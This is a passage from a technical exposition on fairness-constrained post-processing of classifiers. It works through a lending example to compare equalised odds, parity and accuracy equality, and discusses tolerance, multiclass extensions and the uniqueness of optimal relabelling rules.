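Some software leaves these weights out. The objective in Orange Data Mining's *fairness, equal odds postprocessing* is, in the notation here, to minimise F_A − T_A + F_B − T_B. All four rates therefore count equally, however few truly positive or truly negative people a group contains.

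In the running example, leaving out the class frequencies doesn't change the best rule under equalised odds, because the classes are almost the same size. It can change the rule when positives are rare. Suppose the operating points were the same but only 100 people in each group of 1,000 were truly positive. Bringing both groups to (0.2, 0.5) would cause 360 false positives and 100 false negatives, or 460 errors in total, while rejecting everyone would cause only 200. A programme that weights the error rates by class frequency therefore returns the rule that rejects everyone, while one that uses unweighted rates returns (0.2, 0.5).

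Rejecting everyone satisfies this fairness criterion perfectly but makes the classifier useless. To measure how often the optimal rule never assigns some label, Putzel and Lee solved the programme 936 times on synthetic data with three labels. When they minimised the plain error count, 30% of the solutions never assigned at least one label. When they divided each error's weight by the frequency of its true label and group, which amounts to using error rates unweighted by frequency, only 0.2% did. With three groups, this reweighting raised the average rate of correct detection per label by about 12 percentage points but lowered accuracy by about 11.

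The loss should include the frequencies if the aim is to make few errors. If missing a rare positive is worse than an ordinary error, the decision maker should specify how much worse and include that weight in ℓ, rather than rely on a software default.

### The overlap of the parallelograms

For equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues use geometry instead of algebra, plotting the false positive rate horizontally and the true positive rate vertically. The operating points that relabelling can reach in group A fill the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0.8), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.2). Group B's parallelogram has corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.5). Each region is always a parallelogram because swapping all the labels turns the point (F, T) into (1 − F, 1 − T), its reflection through the centre of the plot.

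A point's position in a parallelogram determines which labels the rule changes. On the edge from (0, 0) to the classifier's own point, the rule changes some positive labels to negative and keeps every negative label. On the edge from the classifier's point to (1, 1), it changes some negative labels to positive and keeps every positive label. To reach a point inside the parallelogram, the rule must change some labels of both kinds.

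Equalised odds requires both groups to end at the same point, which must lie in both parallelograms. In the running example, group B's parallelogram lies entirely within group A's, so the overlap is just group B's parallelogram. At a common point (F, T), the expected number of errors is 1,100F + 900(1 − T), since 1,100 people are truly negative and 900 truly positive. As Cruz and Hardt note, exact equality thus reduces the problem to two unknowns, however many groups there are. A linear function on a polygon is smallest at a corner, so there are only four candidates:

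| Common operating point | False positives | False negatives | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 220 | 450 | 670 |
| (1, 1) | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 880 | 450 | 1,330 |

The best is (0.2, 0.5), group B's original operating point.

The result depends on how bad each kind of error is. If approving a defaulter is c times as bad as rejecting someone who would repay, the cost at (0.2, 0.5) is 220c + 450, while the cost of rejecting everyone is 900. Once c exceeds about 2.05, the best rule under equalised odds is to reject all 2,000 applicants. Many lenders would consider a default more than twice as bad as a missed customer. Without the fairness constraint, a lender with c slightly above 2.05 would still approve group A's 500 predicted positives.

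The two parallelograms can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose the classifier had approved only 30 of group B's 600 defaulters instead of 120. Group B would start at (0.05, 0.5), which is outside group A's parallelogram, and group A's point would still be outside group B's. The best corner of the overlap is then at about (0.14, 0.55), where two edges cross. Group A gets there by keeping each positive label with probability 0.68, and group B by changing each negative label to positive with probability 1/11. Both groups end up with randomised decisions and more errors.

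### Solving the example for each criterion

The table shows the best rule under each criterion, with equal opportunity included for comparison.

| Criterion | Changes | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 200 | 320 | 520 |
| Statistical parity | b₀ = 0.265 | 200 | 394 | 594 |
| Equal opportunity | a₁ = 0.625 | 312.5 | 320 | 632.5 |
| Accuracy equality | a₁ = 0.6 (one of several) | 320 | 320 | 640 |
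| Equalised odds | a₁ = 0.6, a₀ = 0.1 | 350 | 320 | 670 |

**Equalised odds.** Group B is already at the target point, so its labels don't change. Group A has to move from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.5), which means solving two equations:

- 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.5
- 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ = 0.2

The solution is a₁ = 0.6 and a₀ = 0.1. We can check this by counting people in group A. Of its 500 predicted positives, 300 keep their label, of whom 240 would repay and 60 would default. Of its 500 predicted negatives, 50 become positive, of whom 10 would repay and 40 would default. The group's approval rate is therefore 250/500 = 0.5 among repayers and 100/500 = 0.2 among defaulters. Rejecting the other 250 repayers and approving 100 defaulters makes 350 errors. Adding group B's 320 brings the total to 670.

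Group A bears the whole cost. (Whether it is acceptable to make the better-served group worse off is a question about applying the rule.)

The rule approves 50 more people in group A, although four fifths of them will default, because it has to match group B's false positive rate as well as its true positive rate. Withdrawing positive labels lowers both of group A's rates. Matching group B's true positive rate by withdrawals alone would give a₁ = 0.625 and a false positive rate of 0.125, which is better for the lender than group B's 0.2 but not equal to it. The new approvals bring the rate back up. Equal opportunity doesn't require equal false positive rates, so its best rule stops at a₁ = 0.625. The 37.5 errors it avoids are all loans to people in group A who default.

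**Statistical parity** requires equal approval rates in the two groups. The base classifier approves 500 people in group A and 320 in group B, and the groups are the same size, so the rule has to close a gap of 180 approvals. It can do this only by withdrawing positive labels in group A, which adds 0.6 errors per change on average, or by approving predicted negatives in group B, which adds 0.41. The best rule therefore makes all 180 changes in group B, approving each predicted negative there with probability b₀ = 180/680, or about 0.265.

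Of the 180 people, about 53 would repay and 127 would default. Group B's false negatives fall from 200 to 147 and its false positives rise from 120 to 247, so its total errors rise from 320 to 394. Group A is unaffected, so all the extra errors and all the extra loans are in group B. Who is worse off depends on the consequences of default. If the lender absorbs the loss, the lender is worse off. If default ruins the borrower's credit, the 127 new defaulters are worse off too.

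The direction of the changes also depends on the costs. If a default is 1.5 times as bad as rejecting someone who would repay (c = 1.5), approving a predicted negative in group B costs 0.76 on average, while withdrawing a positive label in group A costs only 0.5. The best rule would then leave group B alone and take 180 loans away from group A, 144 of them from people who would repay. The best rule switches from adding approvals in group B to withdrawing them in group A when c is about 1.2, so a modest disagreement about the cost of a default can change which group is relabelled.

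Under **accuracy equality**, group B's accuracy can't exceed 0.68, so the best rules leave group B's outputs unchanged and lower group A's accuracy to 0.68, for a total of 640 errors. The added errors are again all in group A. Any such rule with a₁ − a₀ = 0.6 is optimal.

One such rule withdraws 200 of group A's 500 positive labels. It makes 680 correct decisions, which cover the 240 repayers it still approves, the 40 defaulters among the 200 people it newly rejects, and the 400 defaulters already rejected. Another rule keeps all the positive labels and turns 200 negatives positive. It also makes 680 correct decisions, so minimising errors doesn't determine which rule to use. The first rule denies loans to 160 people who would repay, while the second gives loans to 160 people who will default.

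### The price of tolerance

For any of these criteria, requiring exact equality increases expected loss the most. To see how quickly a tolerance reduces this increase for equalised odds, we can follow Cruz and Hardt and let ε limit the larger of the two rate gaps.

In the running example, the best rule leaves group B alone at every tolerance. Raising group B's true positive rate by one point would add 5.6 errors there and save at most 5 in group A, and lowering it would drag group A down further. The solution therefore depends only on how close group A can stay to its own operating point:

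| Tolerance | a₁ | a₀ | Group A's operating point | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | (0.20, 0.50) | 670 |
| 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.05 | (0.17, 0.53) | 640 |
| 0.06 | 0.70 | 0 | (0.14, 0.56) | 610 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 | (0.15, 0.60) | 595 |
| 0.20 | 0.875 | 0 | (0.175, 0.70) | 557.5 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 | (0.20, 0.80) | 520 |

Each percentage point of added tolerance avoids 10 errors until the tolerance reaches 0.06, and 3.75 errors after that. The first six points therefore remove 60 of the 150 errors that exact equality adds, and the next 24 points remove the other 90.

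The saving is larger at first because each extra point of tolerance lets group A's true positive rate rise by one point, which saves 5 false negatives, and its false positive rate fall by one point, which saves 5 false positives. As the tolerance grows, the rule approves fewer likely defaulters, until at 0.06 it approves none. Group A's point has then reached the edge of its parallelogram, and the false positive rate can't fall any further. As the point moves along the edge towards (0.2, 0.8), the false positive rate rises by a quarter of a point for each point of true positive rate, so the net saving is 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 errors.

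The curve of errors against tolerance is convex, meaning that it gets flatter as the tolerance grows. This follows from randomising between rules. Suppose a coin toss for each person chooses between the exact rule, with 670 errors and no gap, and the unchanged classifier, with 520 errors and a gap of 0.3. The mixture has 595 errors and a gap of 0.15. The best rule at a tolerance of 0.15 therefore makes at most 595 errors, and the actual number is about 576. The same argument works for any two points on the curve, so the curve never rises above the straight line between them.

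The minimum error is piecewise linear in the tolerance ε because a linear programme has an optimum at a vertex, where enough constraints hold with equality to determine all the unknowns. This example needs four such equations. Below ε = 0.06 they are b₁ = 1, b₀ = 0 and the two limits on the gaps. While these equations define the solution, the probabilities and the errors change at a constant rate, because ε enters the equations linearly. At 0.06, a₀ = 0 replaces the limit on false positives, and the slope changes. There are finitely many such sets of equations, so there are finitely many pieces.

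The curves for the other two criteria each have a single straight piece here. Under statistical parity, each point of tolerance prevents 4.1 errors until the gap reaches its original 0.18. Under accuracy equality, each point prevents 10 errors until the gap reaches 0.12.

In practice, people trace the curve by solving the programme repeatedly. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* used 15 evenly spaced tolerances, from 0.001 up to the classifier's gap before any correction, beyond which the constraint has no effect. Pichler and colleagues instead fix the lowest acceptable accuracy and find the smallest gap that allows it. For a lender who can accept 610 errors in the running example, that gap is 0.06.

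The minimum error can't rise as the tolerance increases, because every rule allowed under a small tolerance is still allowed under a larger one. But on one of their four datasets, which records whether law graduates passed the bar exam, Putzel and Lee found that performance first improved as they relaxed the constraint and then got worse. This is probably because their plots don't show the two quantities in the programme. The vertical axis is labelled as a Brier score (a squared-error measure of predictions), and the horizontal axis is an average gap between groups, whereas the programme limited each gap separately.

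The tolerance needed to avoid randomising varies a lot. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot for a classifier with scores, a tolerance of 0.05 is enough. In the running example, some of group A's applicants have their outcome decided at random at every tolerance below 0.3. With only two predicted labels, there is no finer distinction that could replace randomising.

### Many labels and groups

With more labels the picture no longer fits on paper, but the programme barely changes. Putzel and Lee multiply a group's table of rates R_g, with a row for each true label and a column for each predicted label, by its transition matrix T_g to get the table of final rates:

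M_g = R_g T_g.

Putzel and Lee use the transposed version, in which columns sum to 1 and the transition matrix comes first. For group A under equalised odds, with the positive label first, R_g has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and T_g has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). Their product has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), so truly positive people are approved half the time and truly negative people a fifth of the time, as required.

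The expected cost is

Σ_g Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(j, i, g) · Pr(G = g, Y = i) · M_g(i, j), summed over i ≠ j.

The cost is linear in T_g because M_g is. Unlike Hardt and colleagues' loss, it can differ between groups, so the decision maker can penalise errors more heavily in a group that has more to lose from them.

The multiclass criteria become linear conditions on M_g. For example, term-by-term equality of odds requires M_g to be the same in every group, while multiclass equality of opportunity requires only its diagonal to be the same.

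For G groups and K labels there are GK² entries, including those the row sums determine. Putzel and Lee's largest real example has two groups and five labels, which are weight categories, so it has 50 entries. Their other three datasets each have two groups and three labels, so they have 18 entries each. These programmes are tiny for modern solvers.

They solved the programme on each dataset with term-by-term equality and the reweighted loss. Measured on the same data, the average disparity fell to zero every time:

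| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 3 | 88% | 88% |
| Cannabis use | 3 | 74% | 71% |
| Weight category | 5 | 78% | 73% |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 3 | 93% | 91% |

These figures confirm that the programme works as intended when the frequencies are known exactly. They don't show how well it works on new data, where results were much worse for three of the four datasets.

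The geometry also carries over. Each group's reachable tables M_g form a convex shape in K(K − 1) dimensions, whose corners come from the K^K rules without randomness (4 for two labels, 27 for three). Under term-by-term equality, the solution is again the best point in the overlap of the groups' shapes. This helps explain two results from the synthetic experiments. In the baseline case, accuracy fell by about 13% with three groups and 8% with two. An extra group can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. With three groups, the change in accuracy was also about 18 percentage points worse when the classifier was close to guessing for one minority group than when it was only mildly biased against that group. A classifier close to guessing for a group gives that group a very thin shape, and equalised odds requires every other group's table to lie inside it.

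### A near-optimality guarantee for any finite set of outcomes

Putzel and Lee assume that the set of possible final labels is the same as the set of true labels. Morgan and Pass drop this assumption in *Achieving Fair Treatment in Algorithmic Classification*. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool used in American courts that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10, although there are only two true labels, reoffending or not. A relabelling rule is a 10-by-10 matrix for each group that turns scores into other scores. For two groups, the programme has 180 unknowns and fewer than 500 constraints, and its size grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes.

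The criterion is an approximate version of equalised odds that Morgan and Pass call ε-fair treatment. It measures the gap between groups as a ratio instead of a difference. Among people with the same true label, the probability of each output in one group may be at most e^ε times its probability in any other group. This constraint is still linear. Morgan and Pass defend the ratio with the example of a classifier that selects a random 1% of minorities, and nobody else, to be searched for weapons. The difference in rates is only 0.01, but the ratio is infinite.

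On this measure, the base classifier in the running example has ε = 0.92. The largest ratio is between the rejection rates of repayers, which are 0.5 in group B and 0.2 in group A, so a repayer in group B is 2.5 times as likely to be rejected as one in group A. The ratio between their approval rates, 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, is 1.6.

The programme's coefficients depend on frequencies that nobody knows exactly. Morgan and Pass therefore prove a guarantee for an algorithm that sees only a sample of people with their group, true label and original output. The algorithm has three steps:

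1. Estimate the frequencies from the sample.
2. Solve the linear programme with these estimates and a limit stricter than ε, to leave room for sampling error.
3. Use the resulting rule, but with a small probability ignore it and give the person a random output.

The third step adds a little noise so that every output has a minimum probability in every group. Without the noise, a score that one group receives only once in 10,000 cases may not appear in the sample for that group, and the estimated ratio would be meaningless.

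With a large enough sample, and except with negligible probability, the rule satisfies ε-fair treatment and is nearly as accurate as possible. For K labels and m groups, where outputs and true labels coincide, its error rate exceeds that of the best exactly fair rule by at most

K(ε + m(K − 1)ε⁴/32).

The second term is negligible for small ε, so with two labels the bound is about 2ε. The proof relies on linearity. A slightly noisy copy of the true optimum satisfies the estimated constraints, so the solution's estimated loss is no higher than that copy's. Since the estimated coefficients are close to the real ones, the solution's real loss can't be much higher than the copy's. A similar bound holds for any linear loss whose coefficients are polynomials in the frequencies. This includes cases like COMPAS, where "accuracy" has no obvious meaning because the scores and the true labels are different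 things.

The guarantee is loose. With ε = 0.05 and two labels, the bound allows 10 percentage points of extra error, or 200 extra errors among the 2,000 people of the running example. Imposing exact equalised odds adds fewer errors than that. Lowering the bound to one percentage point requires an ε of about 0.005, and the required sample grows as ε shrinks. The bound covers only the error from estimation and the added noise, not any error from the fairness constraint. If the frequencies were known, the best ε-fair rule would be at least as accurate as the best exactly fair one, because the exactly fair rule also satisfies the looser constraint.

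## Why an optimal rule exists, and when it is the only one

There is a single optimal rule only if some allowed rule achieves the lowest loss and no other allowed rule matches it. In the running example, both conditions hold under equalised odds, where one rule makes 670 errors and every other fair rule makes more. Under accuracy equality, the lowest loss is 640 errors, but infinitely many rules achieve it.

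All optimal rules have the same loss, because none can have a higher loss than another. A short proof shows that an optimal rule exists. Whether it is the only one depends on the fairness criterion, the losses assigned to errors, and the data.

### Existence

With G groups and K labels, a relabelling rule is a list of GK² numbers. The proof needs four facts about the rules that satisfy the criterion:

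- The set of allowed rules is bounded, because every entry lies between 0 and 1.
- The set is closed. If a sequence of allowed rules converges, its limit is allowed too, because equations and "at most" inequalities still hold in the limit.
- The loss is linear in the entries, and therefore continuous.
- At least one rule is allowed.

Some sequence of allowed rules has losses that approach the lowest possible value. Because the set of allowed rules is bounded, a subsequence converges to a limiting rule. That rule is allowed because the set is closed, and its loss equals the lowest value because the loss is continuous, so it is optimal.

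Only the last fact depends on the criterion, and a single example is enough to prove it. Hardt and colleagues use a constant rule, which satisfies equalised odds because it gives everyone the same label. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) prove more generally that any rule that ignores its input, even a random one, has no gap between groups under parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds.

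Constant rules can fail accuracy equality. In the running example, they are right for half of group A but for 40% or 60% of group B. Choosing each of the K labels with probability 1/K satisfies the criterion. The final label then matches the true one with probability 1/K whatever the true label is, so every group has accuracy 1/K. This rule is very inaccurate, with 1,000 errors among 2,000 people in the running example, but its existence means that the set of fair rules isn't empty. Because it ignores its input, it also satisfies parity and equalised odds, and therefore any combination of the three criteria.

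Other criteria can be impossible to satisfy. In the census experiment of Pichler and colleagues, a high predicted income added 100 points to happiness and each weekly working hour subtracted one. Suppose one group works 42 hours on average and the other 36. A rule can close the 6-point gap by making the first group's rate of positive labels 6 percentage points higher than the second's. But if a positive label were worth only 5 points, no rule could reduce the gap below 1 point, so no optimum would exist for a tolerance smaller than that. They state their theorem, that a minimum exists, for every happiness function and every tolerance, but it needs the extra condition that some rule meets the tolerance.

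Adding further requirements can also leave no rule that satisfies them all. In *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) consider a limit on churn, the share of decisions that differ from those of an existing classifier. In the running example, exact equalised odds requires changing at least 250 labels on average, or 12.5% of them, so no rule can achieve it if at most 10% may be changed.

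Without randomness, an optimal rule may not exist. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025), which is about hierarchical classifiers, not fairness, points out that a finite, nonempty set of options always contains a best one. In the running example, none of the sixteen rules without randomness gives equal accuracies, so the set of allowed rules is empty.

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, find a similar obstacle for classifiers that can use all of a person's features. A deterministic classifier that uses every label in every group can satisfy equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. With random predictions, a non-trivial fair classifier exists under mild assumptions. The parallelograms show why this holds for relabelling. If the base classifier is informative in every group, each group's parallelogram has positive area and is centred on (0.5, 0.5),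 so it contains a disc around that point. The smallest of these discs lies in every parallelogram, and half of it is above the diagonal, where final labels carry information. The best rule may still be trivial, as it is when defaults are costly enough.

The tolerance must also be stated as "at most", because with "less than" there may be no optimal rule. Suppose the gaps under equalised odds had to be less than 0.06. A rule with a largest gap of 0.059 makes 611 errors, and one with a largest gap of 0.0599 makes 610.1. The number of errors can get as close to 610 as we like, but reaching 610 takes a gap of exactly 0.06, which is not allowed. Every allowed rule can therefore be improved. If the tolerance were zero, the gaps would have to be less than zero, so no rule would be allowed.

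The proof is this simple because the number of labels is finite. For classifiers with infinitely many possible inputs, Chzhen and colleagues prove that an optimal rule exists, assuming some rule satisfies every limit with room to spare. Exact equality amounts to two opposite limits that meet, which leaves no room, so their result covers only positive tolerances. The existence theorem in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires a positive tolerance. When a rule only relabels a finite set of outputs, no such condition is needed, even at zero tolerance.

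### How many rows have to be random

Some optimal rule is always a vertex of the set of allowed rules. If an optimal rule isn't a vertex, we can move it in both directions along some line without leaving the set. The loss changes at a constant rate along this line, and that rate must be zero, because otherwise the loss would fall in one direction and the rule wouldn't be optimal. Since the set is bounded, moving along the line eventually brings some entry to zero or, if there is a tolerance, some gap to its limit. Each such move makes one more constraint hold with equality, so after finitely many moves we reach a vertex that is still optimal.

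This limits how much randomness the decision maker needs. At a vertex, the constraints that hold with equality determine all GK² entries, so at least GK² of them must be independent. The row sums provide GK of these. If the criterion provides r more, the remaining GK² − GK − r must come from entries that equal zero, so at most GK + r entries are positive. Each of the GK rows has at least one positive entry, and a random row has at least two, so at most r rows are random.

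In the running example, each best rule randomises the maximum number of rows allowed, one per fairness equation. Statistical parity has one equation, and its best rule randomises only group B's predicted negatives. Equal opportunity also has one equation, and its best rule randomises only group A's predicted positives. Equalised odds has two equations, and its best rule randomises both of group A's rows.

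The bound limits the number of random rows, but each row can contain many people. The one random row under parity contains 680 people, and the two under equalised odds contain all 1,000 members of group A. With a tolerance, only the limits that the rule reaches count towards r. At a tolerance of 0.10 under equalised odds, the gap in true positive rates is at its limit but the gap in false positive rates isn't, so one row is random.

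The bound is less helpful with more labels. Two groups and three labels give six rows, and parity needs at most two of them to be random. Equalised odds has six equations, so the bound allows every row to be random, as it does for any larger number of labels. It still limits the number of nonzero entries, because at least K(K − 1) entries must be zero, or 6 out of 18 for two groups and three labels.

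The bound doesn't apply to optimal rules that aren't vertices. Simplex solvers return a vertex, but an interior-point solver may stop in the middle of a set of tied rules and return one that randomizes more than necessary.

### Using prices to test for uniqueness

Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the fairness constraint shows which rows can be random, and often proves that the rule is unique. For parity in the running example, we add λ errors to the total for every approval in group A and subtract λ errors for every approval in group B. The groups are the same size, so these adjustments cancel under any rule that satisfies parity, and the adjusted total equals the true number of errors. We set λ to 0.41, the expected number of errors added by approving one more predicted negative in group B.

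| Row | Errors added per approval | After the price | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, predicted 1 | −0.60 | −0.19 | 1 |
| A, predicted 0 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 0 |
| B, predicted 1 | −0.25 | −0.66 | 1 |
| B, predicted 0 | 0.41 | 0 | tie |

A rule that follows the last column has the lowest adjusted total of all rules, fair or unfair. If it also satisfies parity, no fair rule can make fewer errors. Parity requires approving 180 of the 680 people in the tied row, so b₀ = 0.265, as before. This optimal rule is unique, because any other would have the same adjusted total, so it would also have to follow the last column, and parity would give it the same b₀.

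Zhang et al. and Chzhen et al. prove versions of this for classifiers that use any features. In both, the optimal classifier randomises only between labels whose adjusted scores are tied. Xian and Zhao explain that the Lagrange multipliers on the fairness constraints identify the ties but don't give the probabilities with which to break them. Here, those probabilities come from the fairness equations.

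Solvers usually report the dual values along with the solution. The optimal rule is unique if the fairness equations have only one solution once every row without a tie is fixed at its best label.

| Criterion | Rows with tied labels | Equations | Optimal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | B, predicted 0 | 1 | One |
| Equal opportunity | A, predicted 1 | 1 | One |
| Equalised odds | Both rows in A | 2 | One |
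| Accuracy equality | Both rows in A | 1 | Infinitely many |

Another test for uniqueness works for any number of labels and doesn't need the dual variables. After solving the programme, one adds the constraint that the loss equal its optimal value, then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each entry of the rule. This takes 2GK² more programmes, all tiny. If the two values agree for every entry, the rule is unique. If they don't, the differences measure how far apart the tied rules are.

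When the tolerance is wide enough that the constraint has no effect, any rule that is optimal without the constraint is also optimal with it. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) states this for classifiers in general. In the running example, the only optimal rule is then to leave every label unchanged. If some row had equal numbers of repayers and defaulters, its final labels would be arbitrary.

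### Equalised odds and the slope of the loss

For two labels and equalised odds, the question can be settled geometrically. If a default is again c times as bad as a missed repayer, the loss at a common operating point (F, T) is 1,100cF + 900(1 − T). Points of equal loss therefore lie on straight lines with slope 1,100c/900, or about 1.22c. Lines further up and to the left have lower loss, so the optimum is where the last of these lines touches the overlap of the parallelograms. That line normally touches the overlap at a single corner, which is then the only optimal operating point.

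The exception is a line parallel to an edge. The overlap is symmetric about (0.5, 0.5), so its edges come in parallel pairs. If the line is parallel to one of these pairs, every point on one edge is optimal and every point on the opposite edge has the highest possible loss. So the operating point is unique exactly when the line is not parallel to any edge.

In the running example, the edges have slopes 2.5 and 0.625. When the two errors are equally bad, the loss has slope 1.22, which lies between them, so (0.2, 0.5) is the only optimum. It remains the only optimum as long as c is between 45/88 and 45/22, or about 0.51 and 2.05.

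The operating point then determines the transition matrices, provided the base classifier is informative in each group. To move a group from (F, T) to (F′, T′), its probabilities t₁ and t₀ of a positive final label must satisfy

- T·t₁ + (1 − T)·t₀ = T′
- F·t₁ + (1 − F)·t₀ = F′.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (T − F)(t₁ − t₀) = T′ − F′. If T and F differ, this determines t₁ − t₀, and either equation then determines t₀. Jiang and Dobriban likewise note that the base rule and the target operating point uniquely determine the randomisation. If T and F are equal, the two equations have the same left-hand side, and many matrices give the same point.

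With more labels, the final rates are M_g = R_g T_g, so they determine the transition matrix T_g whenever the table of base rates R_g is invertible. R_g is not invertible if the classifier never predicts some label in group g, but the undetermined row of T_g then applies to nobody. R_g is also not invertible for a tool like COMPAS, where it has two rows and ten columns, so different transition matrices can produce the same final rates.

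**A worked tie.** At c = 45/22 the loss has slope 2.5, the same as the edge from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.5). Rejecting everyone now costs exactly as much as using group B's operating point, and so does every mixture of the two. Let s be the probability of using the equalised-odds rule for a given person, who is otherwise rejected:

| s | a₁ | a₀ | b₁ | Approvals | Cost of defaults | Cost of rejected repayers | Total |
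|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 335 | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 670 | 450 | 450 | 900 |

The lender has no reason to prefer one row of this table over another, but one of the optimal rules gives loans to 670 people and another gives loans to nobody. The rule in the middle row of the table randomises three rows of the transition matrices, one more than a rule at a vertex would.

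Awasthi and colleagues remark that the programme for equalised odds may have more than one solution, for example when half the population is truly positive. Adding the same number to all four probabilities a₁, a₀, b₁ and b₀ raises every true and false positive rate by that number, so the groups' operating points stay equal. The extra false positives offset the false negatives avoided, so the number of errors doesn't change.

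The remark applies only if all four probabilities stay between 0 and 1, and usually no shift satisfies that condition. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the lines of equal loss have slope 1. If T is greater than F in a group, the edges of its parallelogram have slopes T/F, which is above 1, and (1 − T)/(1 − F), which is below 1. The edges of the overlap are pieces of these edges, so none of them has slope 1, and the optimum is unique. If the classifier is worse than guessing in some group, swapping its labels in that group leads to the same conclusion.

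The proof of one of their theorems is consistent with this. For an informative classifier and four equally common combinations of group and true label, they show that the smallest of the four probabilities can be set to 0, and that another must then be 1. The probabilities then span the whole interval from 0 to 1, so no shift is possible.

An optimal rule can be shifted and remain optimal if the classifier is no better than guessing in one group. That group's parallelogram collapses to the diagonal, which has slope 1, and so does the overlap between the groups. Every rule that approves everyone with the same probability p is then optimal.

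In another proof, they treat separately the case where T/F in some group equals the ratio of negatives to positives in the population, and show that a constant rule is then optimal. With plain error counts, that ratio is the slope of the loss and T/F is the slope of the edge from (0, 0) to the group's operating point, so this case is a tie like the one in the worked example.

### Ties under parity and accuracy equality

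Under parity, too, the optimal rule is not unique at certain costs. The best rule switches from relabelling group B to relabelling group A when a default costs 93/77 (about 1.21) times as much as a missed repayer. At that ratio, the 180 changes can be split between the groups in any way, so the groups' shared selection rate can be anything from 0.32 to 0.50 at the same cost. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves that the optimal selection rates under parity always form an interval, which is a single point when the optimum is unique. For continuous scores, *Set to Be Fair* (2025) proves that the optimal predictor under parity is almost surely unique in a related setting where a classifier may return several labels.

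Under accuracy equality, several rules usually tie for optimal. If group B's outputs are left unchanged, the constraint fixes the number of errors in group A, so every way of meeting it has the same loss. The optimal rules are those with a₁ − a₀ = 0.6, which form a line segment. As a₀ goes from 0 to 0.4, group A's operating point moves from (0.12, 0.48) to (0.52, 0.88), and its selection rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

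The same tie occurs whenever a group's accuracy has to fall below its highest attainable value. The rules with a given accuracy lie on a line in the square of possible values for a₁ and a₀, and a line meets the square in a single point only at a corner. Weighting the two types of error differently removes the tie if the weights appear only in the loss. The tie remains if the fairness criterion uses the same weights, so that it equalises the average weighted error per person.

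### Choosing between tied rules

*To Each Metric Its Decoding* recommends picking one of the tied options at random, since they all have the same expected risk, and adds that ties never occur with estimated probabilities. This last claim is nearly true for ties that require two slopes to be exactly equal, because the smallest change in the data breaks them. But it is false for accuracy equality, where the tie persists as long as one group's accuracy has to be lowered. A random pick isn't harmless in that case, because the people affected care which rule is used.

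An obvious way to choose is to change as few labels as possible. Here it fails. Each changed label in group A adds 0.6 errors on average, whichever row it comes from, and the rule has to add 120 errors. So every optimal rule changes 200 labels. Other ways of choosing do pick out a single rule:

| Choice | a₁ | a₀ | Approvals in A | Repayers rejected in A | Defaulters approved in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
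| Fewest defaults | 0.60 | 0 | 300 | 260 | 60 |
| Same selection rate as B | 0.62 | 0.02 | 320 | 250 | 70 |
| A's selection rate unchanged | 0.80 | 0.20 | 500 | 160 | 160 |
| Fewest repayers rejected | 1 | 0.40 | 700 | 60 | 260 |

The rule that keeps group A's selection rate unchanged suits a lender with a fixed budget, but it takes loans away from 100 people, 80 of whom would repay, and gives loans to 100 others, 80 of whom would default. That would be hard to explain to anyone who lost a loan. The rule also randomises both of group A's rows, while the rules at the two ends of the segment randomise only one.

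A second objective is more defensible, because the decision maker has to say what else matters. One solves the programme once to find the optimal loss, then optimises the second objective over the rules that achieve that loss. In software, allowing a very small margin on the loss is safer, because rounding could otherwise leave no allowed rule.

The second objective can be another fairness criterion, such as parity, which picks the rule that matches group B's selection rate. In this example the same rule also satisfies equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 0.5 in both groups, but only because group B's true positive rate is exactly one half. For a decision maker who has settled on accuracy equality, this is the most attractive rule in the table because it removes two further disparities at no extra loss.

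A strictly curved second objective always has a single optimum, whereas a linear one can itself end in a tie. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for entropy, which measures how evenly a rule spreads its probabilities over the labels. They do this to get a formula that is easier to compute with, but it also makes the optimum unique. The probability of each label becomes proportional to exp(β/τ), where β is the label's score adjusted by the multipliers on the fairness constraints and τ is the weight on entropy. As τ shrinks to zero in the running example, the rule approaches a₁ = 0.8 and a₀ = 0.2, which keeps group A's selection rate unchanged. For any positive τ, however, every label has a positive probability, so every row's label is random.

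Awasthi and colleagues instead assume that the method returns a constant rule whenever one is optimal. This simplifies their proofs, but it would be a severe policy. In the worked tie, it would turn away 450 people who would repay in order to avoid 220 defaults.

### Why the loss is stable when the rule isn't

When two rules nearly tie in cost, a tiny change in the data can replace the optimal rule with a very different one. Suppose a default costs exactly twice as much as a missed repayer. Under equalised odds, the operating point (0.2, 0.5) then costs 890 and rejecting everyone costs 900, so the lender approves 670 people. Suppose an audit then finds that three defaulters in group B, recorded with predicted label 0, actually had predicted label 1. Group B's false positive rate rises from 0.2 to 0.205, and matching its operating point now costs 901, so the best rule is to reject all 2,000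 applicants. Correcting three records reduces approvals from 670 to zero, although the lowest cost rises only from 890 to 900.

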